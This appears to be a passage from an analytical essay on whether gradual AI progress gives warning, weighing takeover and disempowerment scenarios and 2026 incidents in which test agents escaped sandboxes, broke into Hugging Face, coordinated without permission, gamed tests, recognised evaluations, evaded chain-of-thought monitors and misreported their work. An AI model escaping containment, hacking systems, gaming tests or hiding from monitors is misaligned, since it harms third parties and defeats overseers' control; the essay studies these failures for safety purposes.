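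Leaks are one way rivals could catch up. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. Unlike a stolen bomb design, a copied AI model is already a working product, so the thief has no factory to build, although running the model on a large scale still takes a lot of chips.

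Christiano's main objection was that a company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up revenue, while competitors who sell theirs can spend the money on computing power and research. If AI is making the economy grow very fast, investors who could afford to fund a secretive project one year might be relatively poor the next. Companies can avoid part of this cost by selling access to their models while keeping their methods secret. Governments could avoid more of it because they can fund a project with taxes.

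Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo thought this would be hard, because the members would have to share their research without the leader getting hold of it. The leader's size also matters, because a project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match everyone else. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this implausible for a company. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't need to fight a government if it could gain control of one through lobbying and persuasion.

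Kokotajlo himself found the biggest flaw, which these objections had missed. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects to identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. If each car accelerates under its own power, the distance between them grows while the gap in time stays at three seconds. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the distance hardly grows and the gap in time shrinks. The wind represents published research and better chips, which everyone can use.

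The factor of 4 in the eight-month example assumes that each project's extra speed comes from its own progress. If all the extra speed comes from shared progress instead, the leader stays ahead by the original factor of 1.6, and its rival needs only 2.7 months to catch up at the new pace.

Kokotajlo withdrew his original argument and concluded that the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is to keep a lead. He still thought it plausible that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could gain a decisive advantage. This depends on whether the acceleration comes from the company's own tools or from progress that all companies share. METR found that Anthropic's staff were working with internal models that nobody else could use, which is closer to the first case. However, if other leading companies have equally good internal models,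 their relative positions may change little.

### Goals that people can measure

AI could also cause a catastrophe without any project taking the lead. In the March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes two ways this could happen once people use AI throughout the economy.

The first argument starts from the fact that trial and error works only for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano gives similar pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing a person's wealth on paper versus increasing their control over resources. Machine learning makes the first goal in each pair much easier to achieve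 but does less for the second.

In Christiano's scenario, police forces might use AI to reduce complaints, and later do so mainly by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Shareholders might own increasingly valuable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing they have some influence. People would correct the worst measures at first. As the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI for the corrections too, and those systems would also work towards something measurable. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would get richer for a while. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily.

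Sienicki and Sienicki give a condition under which imperfect measures are safe. If a measure never differs from what people really want by more than ε, for any strategy the system could choose, then the strategy with the best measured score is at most 2ε worse than the truly best one. For example, if the measure is never off by more than three points out of a hundred, people lose at most six. But the condition must hold for every strategy, and a measure that is accurate for everything people have tried may be badly wrong for the unusual strategies that a stronger system finds. Greater capability can therefore turn a harmless flaw in a measure into a serious one, so harm need not grow in proportion to capability.

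Misleading targets are a familiar problem, and Christiano himself says that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. Line 3 therefore holds for those stages, but it fails if people become unable to correct the problem, because no society has experienced that with its own institutions.

Christiano's second story is about systems that seek influence. Training favours behaviour that scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because developers will then use it more. He finds some reassurance in gradual training, because a system might learn roughly the right goals before it was capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. But later, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a small improvement in its goals. He didn't know how often training would produce such systems, and researchers since then haven't agreed on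 a figure.

AI systems that seek influence would be useful and well-behaved for as long as that was the best way to gain it. The danger would come once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a large cyberattack might set off the failures, and the systems would then gain more by taking control than by cooperating. Failures can spread like this only if the systems are connected or alike. If ten essential services each have an independent 1% chance of failing this year, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10²⁰. If all ten run on the same model, which has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance is one in a hundred.

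Capability could rise smoothly right up to this abrupt ending. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo called a version of this story the most plausible route to disaster. In the discussion below the review, he described the event more bluntly as a coup by AI systems.

Christiano's stories also suggest that small steps can be trusted only if people can go back. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating work to a hundred billion AI workers. He argued that by then almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system that didn't want the change reversed, and that together these systems could prevent a reversal. People might find it easy to reverse any single decision to delegate work, even though they couldn't reverse all of them.

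### Losing influence while growing richer

Christiano's second story needs AI systems with bad goals, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system schemes against them. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People can deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to work, think and fight for them, so an institution that badly neglects human needs eventually weakens itself. The second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always needed people.

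AI could make both the economy and the government less dependent on ordinary people. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century. A shop can sell coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere. A government that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits also has less reason to keep its citizens productive or to listen to them. Oil states provide some evidence for this, since many governments that live off oil are not very accountable to their people. Norway is an exception, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

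Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition drives the process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't. Employment law and payroll taxes make people more expensive, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Workers and employers who expect a job to disappear stop investing in the skills for it, which makes replacing people more attractive. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, so attempts to protect people through politics face the same pressure.

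Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less and less say in how the economy is run. The table shows how this could look if people started with control of 99% of all income, and their income grew by 3% a year while the income AI systems control grew by 30% a year. These rates are also invented.

| Year | Human income compared with the start | Share of income that people control |
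|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times | 99% |
| 10 | 1.3 times | 91% |
| 20 | 1.8 times | 48% |
| 30 | 2.4 times | 8% |
| 40 | 3.3 times | under 1% |

In this scenario, people get richer every year, so a government that watched living standards would see nothing wrong. Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people could not afford necessities even while the economy boomed.

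The weakest point in the argument is the table's assumption that AI systems control their income. Machines don't normally own things. If people own the AI systems, the profits go to people, and the main danger is that they go to very few. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may be unable to supervise work that is too fast and complicated to follow, so the systems would control it in practice. That is plausible for some decisions, just as managers can take control when owners leave everything to them. But owners can dismiss managers, and laws could let people keep the same power over AI systems for as long as someone enforces them. The argument shows that people could lose influence gradually, but it is less convincing that they would do so by default.

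Gradual loss of control challenges line 3 more than a story about one rebellious machine does. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), no single system or event causes this kind of loss of control, so most prevention would have to happen after release, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. A developer could test every model thoroughly, find each one safe, and still contribute to the loss of control.

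The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposed a related route in 2025, in which damage accumulates until society is too weak to withstand a shock. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario, which combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, a loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each harm is serious but not fatal, and Kasirzadeh compares the process to boiling a frog slowly. For example, a society with a 99% chance of getting through each year's crises has an 82% chance of getting through twenty years. If weakened resilience lowers the annual chance to 95%, the twenty-year chance falls to 36%.

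Kasirzadeh's scenario best matches the prediction in line 3, because most of the risks on her list are familiar. It shows that familiar risks could combine into an unfamiliar disaster. Further argument is needed to connect such a disaster to human extinction or permanent collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places under very different conditions, and that even an unprecedented global disaster might leave enough survivors to rebuild.

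### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out resistance. He says that all the feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse. Companies use money to gain political power and use that power to make more money, while nobody else intervenes. Real societies, he argues, notice such changes, argue about them and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters on strike in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI displaces may be highly skilled and well placed to organise.

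Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protection and AI laws, the Chinese government tightly controls companies, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent being told what to do by a machine. He imagines "AI-loyalists" in conflict with an anti-AI resistance. He suggests that fear of advanced AI could transform society before advanced AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity". This upheaval might even stop the development people feared.

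This is a convincing criticism of smooth scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it would fail, but a process that depends on billions of people is unlikely to follow one path for decades. If several large regions keep people in charge, the loss of influence won't be global and may not be permanent.

It is less successful as a reason for reassurance. The Luddites lost, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. The screenwriters did better, winning limits on how studios could use AI, but a strike works because an employer needs the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that AI removes this need. As a rough model, suppose that people's anger grows with a, the share of work that AI does, and that their bargaining power is the share they still do, 1 − a. The pressure they can apply is then

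a × (1 − a).

In this model, workers' ability to resist is greatest when AI does half the work. At 90%, it is the same as at 10%, although far more people have lost their jobs. Votes don't depend on employment in the same way, so democracies would keep another means of resistance as long as governments respected elections. If the model is even partly right, resistance is more likely to succeed early than late, but people who find gradual change reassuring see little reason to act early.

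Jedlička expects that struggles over AI may turn violent, within countries or between them, and Christiano thinks automated systems are most likely to fail together during a period of conflict. Jedlička also accepts that a government might suppress resistance and entrench the system for decades, and that disempowerment could continue for a long time before any revolt. He grants that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they will do so when the technology is more intelligent than they are. His example is fossil fuels, whose harm became clear only after economies depended on them. His critique makes the future harder to predict, and some of the possibilities it adds are worse than those it replaces.

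### What continuity does change

Kulveit, who believes in continuity and helped write the best-known account of gradual disempowerment, writes in *Continuity Assumptions* that "continuity does not imply safety". He thinks that even if developers aligned individual AI systems almost perfectly, so that each did what its users wanted, people could still end up powerless and with no idea what was going on.

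Kulveit also thinks that continuity makes some disaster scenarios less likely. Yudkowsky had published a numbered list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and Kulveit judged that thirteen of them depended heavily on a sudden jump. If capability rises continuously, people probably get more than one attempt at making AI safe, and they can use systems of roughly human ability to help make later systems safe. A gradualist can fairly count this as a reason for reassurance, though we need evidence to tell how much early failures teach people about later ones.

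Readers tested the claim with an extreme case in which a new algorithm takes a system from a preschool child's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, with no jump at any moment. Kulveit maintained that continuity would still help, because a sensible developer would watch the training run and stop it at about human level. Someone objected that the system might pretend to have stopped improving. Another participant thought even a two-year transition would make little difference, since competition would rule out a pause and the hard problems would take longer than that to solve. Continuity therefore helps only if somebody is watching, can trust the measurements and is willing to stop.

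Another point in Kulveit's essay counts directly against line 3. A sudden takeoff would bring powerful AI into a world much like today's, but in a gradual one, as Christiano also argued, weaker systems will have transformed the world first. Things will already be strange before powerful AI makes them stranger, and people's present intuitions may be a poor guide to that period. A gradual path makes the setting less familiar, though it also gives people time to get used to it.

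Noah Smith went further in November 2026, arguing that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not matter much because steady progress could be as dangerous. He pointed out that within about three years AI had gone from failing at simple addition to solving mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and that nobody calls this an explosion. He expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years at the present rate, and people living through that change might be unable to tell it from an explosion.

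He is right that the danger depends on what AI can do and how quickly people can respond, and that progress can outpace their response without accelerating. But he also thinks that safety research might keep up with steady progress and would immediately fall behind in an explosion, so by his own account an explosion is more dangerous.

Smith also doubts that slowing AI down would achieve much, because halving the pace might delay an explosion by only a few years, from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. The margin calculation suggests that he underestimates the benefit. If safeguards improve by 25% a year regardless of AI's pace, halving the pace of capability growth, from 96% a year to 40%, would make a twofold margin last four times as long. Halving it again, to about 18%, would make the margin grow. But much safety research uses the newest models, so a slowdown would probably slow the safeguards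 too. If both slowed by half, the margin would last only twice as long.

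## Incidents and tests: whether early failures give warning and time to correct

Kulveit's hope that continuity gives people more than one attempt at making AI safe depends on what they learn from the early attempts. The best practical case for reassurance is that they will learn a lot. If capability rises without large jumps, some precursor system will cheat, deceive people or escape its developer's control before a stronger system can do the same with grave results. Developers will see the failure, work out its cause and build the remedy into later systems. This argument requires only that developers have time to fix each failure before the next one occurs, not that takeoff last decades.

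It makes four predictions, and the events of 2026 allow a first test of each:

1. Milder failures come before serious ones.
2. Developers notice them promptly.
3. Developers respond adequately.
4. What they learn from weaker systems still works on stronger ones.

### Google DeepMind's assumption

Google DeepMind's plans include a careful version of this argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company intends to prevent AI from causing harm that affects humanity as a whole. Its first author, Rohin Shah, argued in a 2019 interview that early failures would serve as practice.

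Shah and colleagues assume that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, but not necessarily with calendar time. They therefore think developers can test safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken beliefs as they go. Developers can prepare for abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale and leave more distant ones for later. For example, they can strengthen sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where models run, before any model can copy itself out of one.

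On this view, some surprises are tolerable if they are rare, confined to a narrow ability, and smaller than a jump from complete failure at a task to reliable success. Shah and colleagues argue that the worst harms require complex plans, which an unreliable system couldn't carry out. This is doubtful if the system can keep trying, because with a 5% chance of success per attempt, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

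They support the assumption with four claims. One is AI Impacts' finding that large jumps are rare. They expect such jumps to be rare in a field with thousands of researchers because a breakthrough on one problem usually leaves other problems holding back overall progress.

The second claim is that broad test scores are fairly predictable. Owen, cited in support, found that one can forecast such scores across a tenfold increase in computation to within 20 percentage points. An error of that size could still hide an important change.

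The third claim concerns single tasks. Shah and colleagues searched the research on emergence and found only a few cases in which a model's accuracy went from chance level to more than 90%. The two cases they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation, an unusually large increase from one model to the next. They accept much of the scoring critique but question how much it helps, because researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, and people often care about the measure that jumped.

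They are unconvinced by the specific proposals for how AI capabilities might jump in the future. They take threshold effects most seriously, but expect them to be minor because other technologies also have thresholds and rarely improve in jumps. They worry more about outsiders discovering a better way to use a model already on sale, because many people would then gain abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

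### The assumptions that go with it

Two of the paper's other assumptions are less reassuring. Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why AI would stop improving at the level of the most capable humans. They also think it plausible that automated research will speed up AI progress in a runaway loop, which means that e could be positive in the simpler growth model. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates when λ/β is greater than 1, where λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. An estimate of this ratio from computer chess is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The median estimate in other fields is above 1, but the difference is not statistically significant. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate, and Shah and colleagues plan for the case in which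 it does.

Acceleration matters because continuity per unit of input gives warning in units of input, while people need days and months to act. Suppose a mild failure appears when inputs are g orders of magnitude short of the level at which the serious one appears. If inputs grow by r orders of magnitude a year, the warning lasts

W = g/r years.

With g at 0.5, the warning lasts six months if inputs grow tenfold a year, but only about two weeks if they grow tenfold a month. People must notice the problem, agree on what to do and fix it within that time. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. They expect to foresee the risks they have set aside, as long as that research accelerates in parallel.

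The paper leaves the new risks of superintelligence to future work and treats gradual disempowerment as outside its scope. It also warns that developers can't wait to see the most severe harms in the real world before deciding how to prevent them. It uses continuity as a reason to think that a demanding safety programme could work, and doesn't support going without one.

### OpenAI's case for releasing systems in steps

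In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to imagine the arrival of AGI as a single moment of transformation, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argues that if progress were discontinuous, developers would have to practice by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2 in 2019. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so OpenAI concludes that on this view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

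In the same statement, OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, and that the transformation will start within a few years. So OpenAI does not accept that takeoff will be slow or that the risks will be familiar. It also says that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

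Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. A developer can learn from a release only after making it, so a policy of learning from releases is safe only if the mistakes are small enough to survive. OpenAI had acknowledged this in an earlier statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which said the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of release shifted.

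### Whether milder failures came first

The best-documented failure so far took place before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer, got out of the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and datasets, apparently to look for answers to the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The table combines OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

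| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team observes both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the test continue |
| 4 July | The agents' activity crashes a shared internal service |
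| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents were responsible |

The milder failures came first. Over two months, agents went from leaving notes to attacking another company, and OpenAI later found that cheating of this general kind had become more common during training. OpenAI traces such cheating back to a boat-racing program from about a decade ago that collected the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

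KQED reports that in April, a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from an isolated system and send a message once it was out. The model did so and then, without being asked, found its way to the wider internet. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

The damage was serious but limited. Axios reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

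But the July failure differed from the May one in more than size. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart shared discoveries, divided up the work and influenced one another. One recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this behaviour.

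The failure was also concentrated in tasks that the agents had no legitimate way to complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved. A developer who looked only at ordinary tasks would have seen much less of the failure.

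### How long it took to notice

Someone at OpenAI saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. But the people who handled the service failure in early July didn't know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. They accidentally cleared the board when they rebuilt the service, and then restarted the tests. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

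The company also took eight days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to the alert that revealed it. By then, Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in and gone public. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

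A gradualist can reply that OpenAI had a way to notice the problem but wasn't using it in these tests. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI already used automated monitors to read that reasoning in many training runs. When it later ran its current monitors on the records from the tests, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. This is encouraging, though OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it knew about the incident, and a warning so close to the attack would still have been late.

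Other intrusions took longer to discover. OpenAI began a broad review of its agents' activity after the July attack, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Its agents had reached Australian government websites, among others. Many of these organisations seem to have found out only because OpenAI went back through its records, which is much less reassuring than detecting the intrusions as they happened.

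On 20 September, another research model got limited access to the internet during training. In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim. If it is true, the delay in noticing had fallen from days to minutes, and the slowest part was now deciding to stop. Under OpenAI's rule from August, staff were supposed to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. On California's account, either nobody put this alert in the most severe class or the rule didn't work.

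OpenAI then tried to shorten the last step. A central control can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to a summary of OpenAI's 18 November policy statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, by the Chinese technology news site IT Home. A person or an automated system still has to give the order.

### Whether the responses were adequate

The most favourable example for gradualists is less famous. OpenAI gave a few of its staff access to a model built for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model, started to monitor whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. This appears to be the model that, according to KQED, had escaped its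 sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. The failure was small, and the response followed the precursor argument almost exactly.

The Hugging Face attack produced a larger response. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that OpenAI locked away the research model, paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and required monitoring of reasoning whenever its stronger models used tools in training or tests. These steps slowed OpenAI's training and addressed several of the causes it had identified.

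After the escape of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

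The results show that the defences put in place after July were far from complete, though it is better to find flaws on purpose than through an attack. In October, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of them, according to The Straits Times, could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

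Companies also have to give up something valuable, such as a planned release, when the evidence calls for it. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Eight weeks or so may have been enough to correct the fault, but outsiders have little basis for judging.

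Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its own commitment. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. One argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But if every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to pause when several were level, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. Even with the weaker commitment, Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

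In November, OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations access to some internal models, data and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether anyone could detect it.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that Sam Altman had promised access equal to an employee's, and this is less. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for its conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The arrangement has the same weakness as METR's assessment of Anthropic, because readers may have to trust conclusions whose basis they can't see.

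Whether OpenAI's responses were adequate depends on the standard. They were real, expensive and faster each time, but they came after the failures, and the second escape came less than four weeks after the company published its account of the first. Under the warning formula, OpenAI had about 46 days between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack on Hugging Face, and failed to use them. If progress had been twice as fast, it would have had about 23.

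### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Some lessons clearly carry over from earlier systems to later ones. OpenAI built a test of how often its model would break into computing infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. Adding the instructions and surrounding software that the model uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The company already knew how to make the behaviour much rarer but hadn't applied that knowledge to its internal tests. A gradualist can fairly say that OpenAI failed to use what it had learned from precursor systems, and that this failure is easy to correct.

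Training meant to correct one fault may also have caused another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may have come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Before the July attack, training had also rewarded some OpenAI agents for getting answers by forbidden means.

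A deeper difficulty is that stronger models are better at recognising when someone is testing them. A developer wants to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real. Let b be the rate of bad behaviour in real use and q the share of tests that the model recognises. In the worst case, where it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, the measured rate is

m = b × (1 − q).

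Suppose two generations of a model both misbehave in 1% of tests, but the older one recognises half its tests and the newer one recognises 90%. If neither misbehaves when it recognises a test, their real rates are 2% and 10%, so the newer model misbehaves five times as often. These rates are upper bounds, because models may also misbehave in tests they recognise.

Even so, the trend is unfavourable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reviews OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. thezvi argues that equal scores on increasingly misleading tests mean that developers are losing ground. The formula supports his argument if recognition changes behaviour, and developers need to find out how much it does.

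OpenAI also reports that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This is probably the most important evidence against the fourth prediction, because this monitoring was OpenAI's main remedy after July. Monitors that would have caught the agents in July work only as long as a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. thezvi accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but expects them to lose much of their value in the cases that matter most.

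Developers can respond by watching models' actions more closely, limiting what they can access and studying their internal workings, none of which depends on a model writing down its reasoning honestly. But each time an old safeguard weakens, developers have to build and test a new one on a system stronger than those they learned from. OpenAI's caveat that earlier lessons are not definitive looks more important now than it did in 2025.

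### What the record cannot show

The public learns about only some incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more, the first under a new disclosure process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*; Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). California's lawsuit says that by the time of filing, the company had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK notes that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. If both figures are right, about two thirds of the known cases were not public.

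California's AI law is of little use for learning from mild failures. KQED reports that it requires large developers to report critical incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running. The independent investigation of the July attack was also narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June.

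More reports don't necessarily mean more failures. Better monitors find more incidents, and a company that publishes its incidents looks worse than one that doesn't look for any. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every large developer faces such risks and that California had singled out one company, according to Inc. Russia. There is also no comparison group, because nobody can rerun 2026 with slower releases or stricter rules to see whether fewer systems would have escaped.

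The most important gap in the incident record is that no known incident has caused irreversible harm. This is good news, but it is weak evidence against rare disasters. If 80 independent incidents of the same kind had all ended without catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in each could still be as high as 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 80 incidents would have a 95% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. The real incidents were neither independent nor alike, and some were trivial, so the calculation shows only how weak the evidence from a record of this length is. Past incidents become an even poorer guide as models get stronger.

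In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents behaving in the same way could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports the warning, which is a forecast by the head of a competing company, not a finding. In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly said that losses of control had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets.

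### Learning from incidents or getting used to them

A gradualist can read 2026 as a success for learning step by step. From models not yet strong enough to do lasting damage, developers learned that agents would cooperate without permission, that tests needed the same safeguards as products, and that staff needed clear authority to stop a run. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and spent heavily in response. It now detects escapes sooner, tests its defences by attacking them, and lets outsiders examine some of its work. If developers had gone straight to extremely capable agents, they would have learned these lessons under much worse conditions.

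The other reading is that people are becoming used to events that would once have made them stop. The staff who received the June alert saw agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network and decided the test could continue. In November, days after a state sued OpenAI over a loss of control, the company released a model that it rates as more capable at hacking and better at evading some monitors. Altman has said that people soon treat wonders as routine, and they may come to treat warnings the same way if early failures cause little harm.

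False alarms could make this worse, because people who hear AI blamed for ordinary faults have less reason to listen to the next warning. When technical problems disrupted Microsoft, American aviation and a large bank in November, the United States homeland security secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and IBTimes UK reports no evidence that AI was involved.

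There is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's engineers have learned from each failure. There is less evidence that companies have become more willing to stop before a failure, since the largest pauses came after agents had already escaped. The best counterexample is the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The precursor argument depends on companies making such decisions repeatedly, including when a competitor is about to overtake them and the evidence comes from tests that the model may have recognised.
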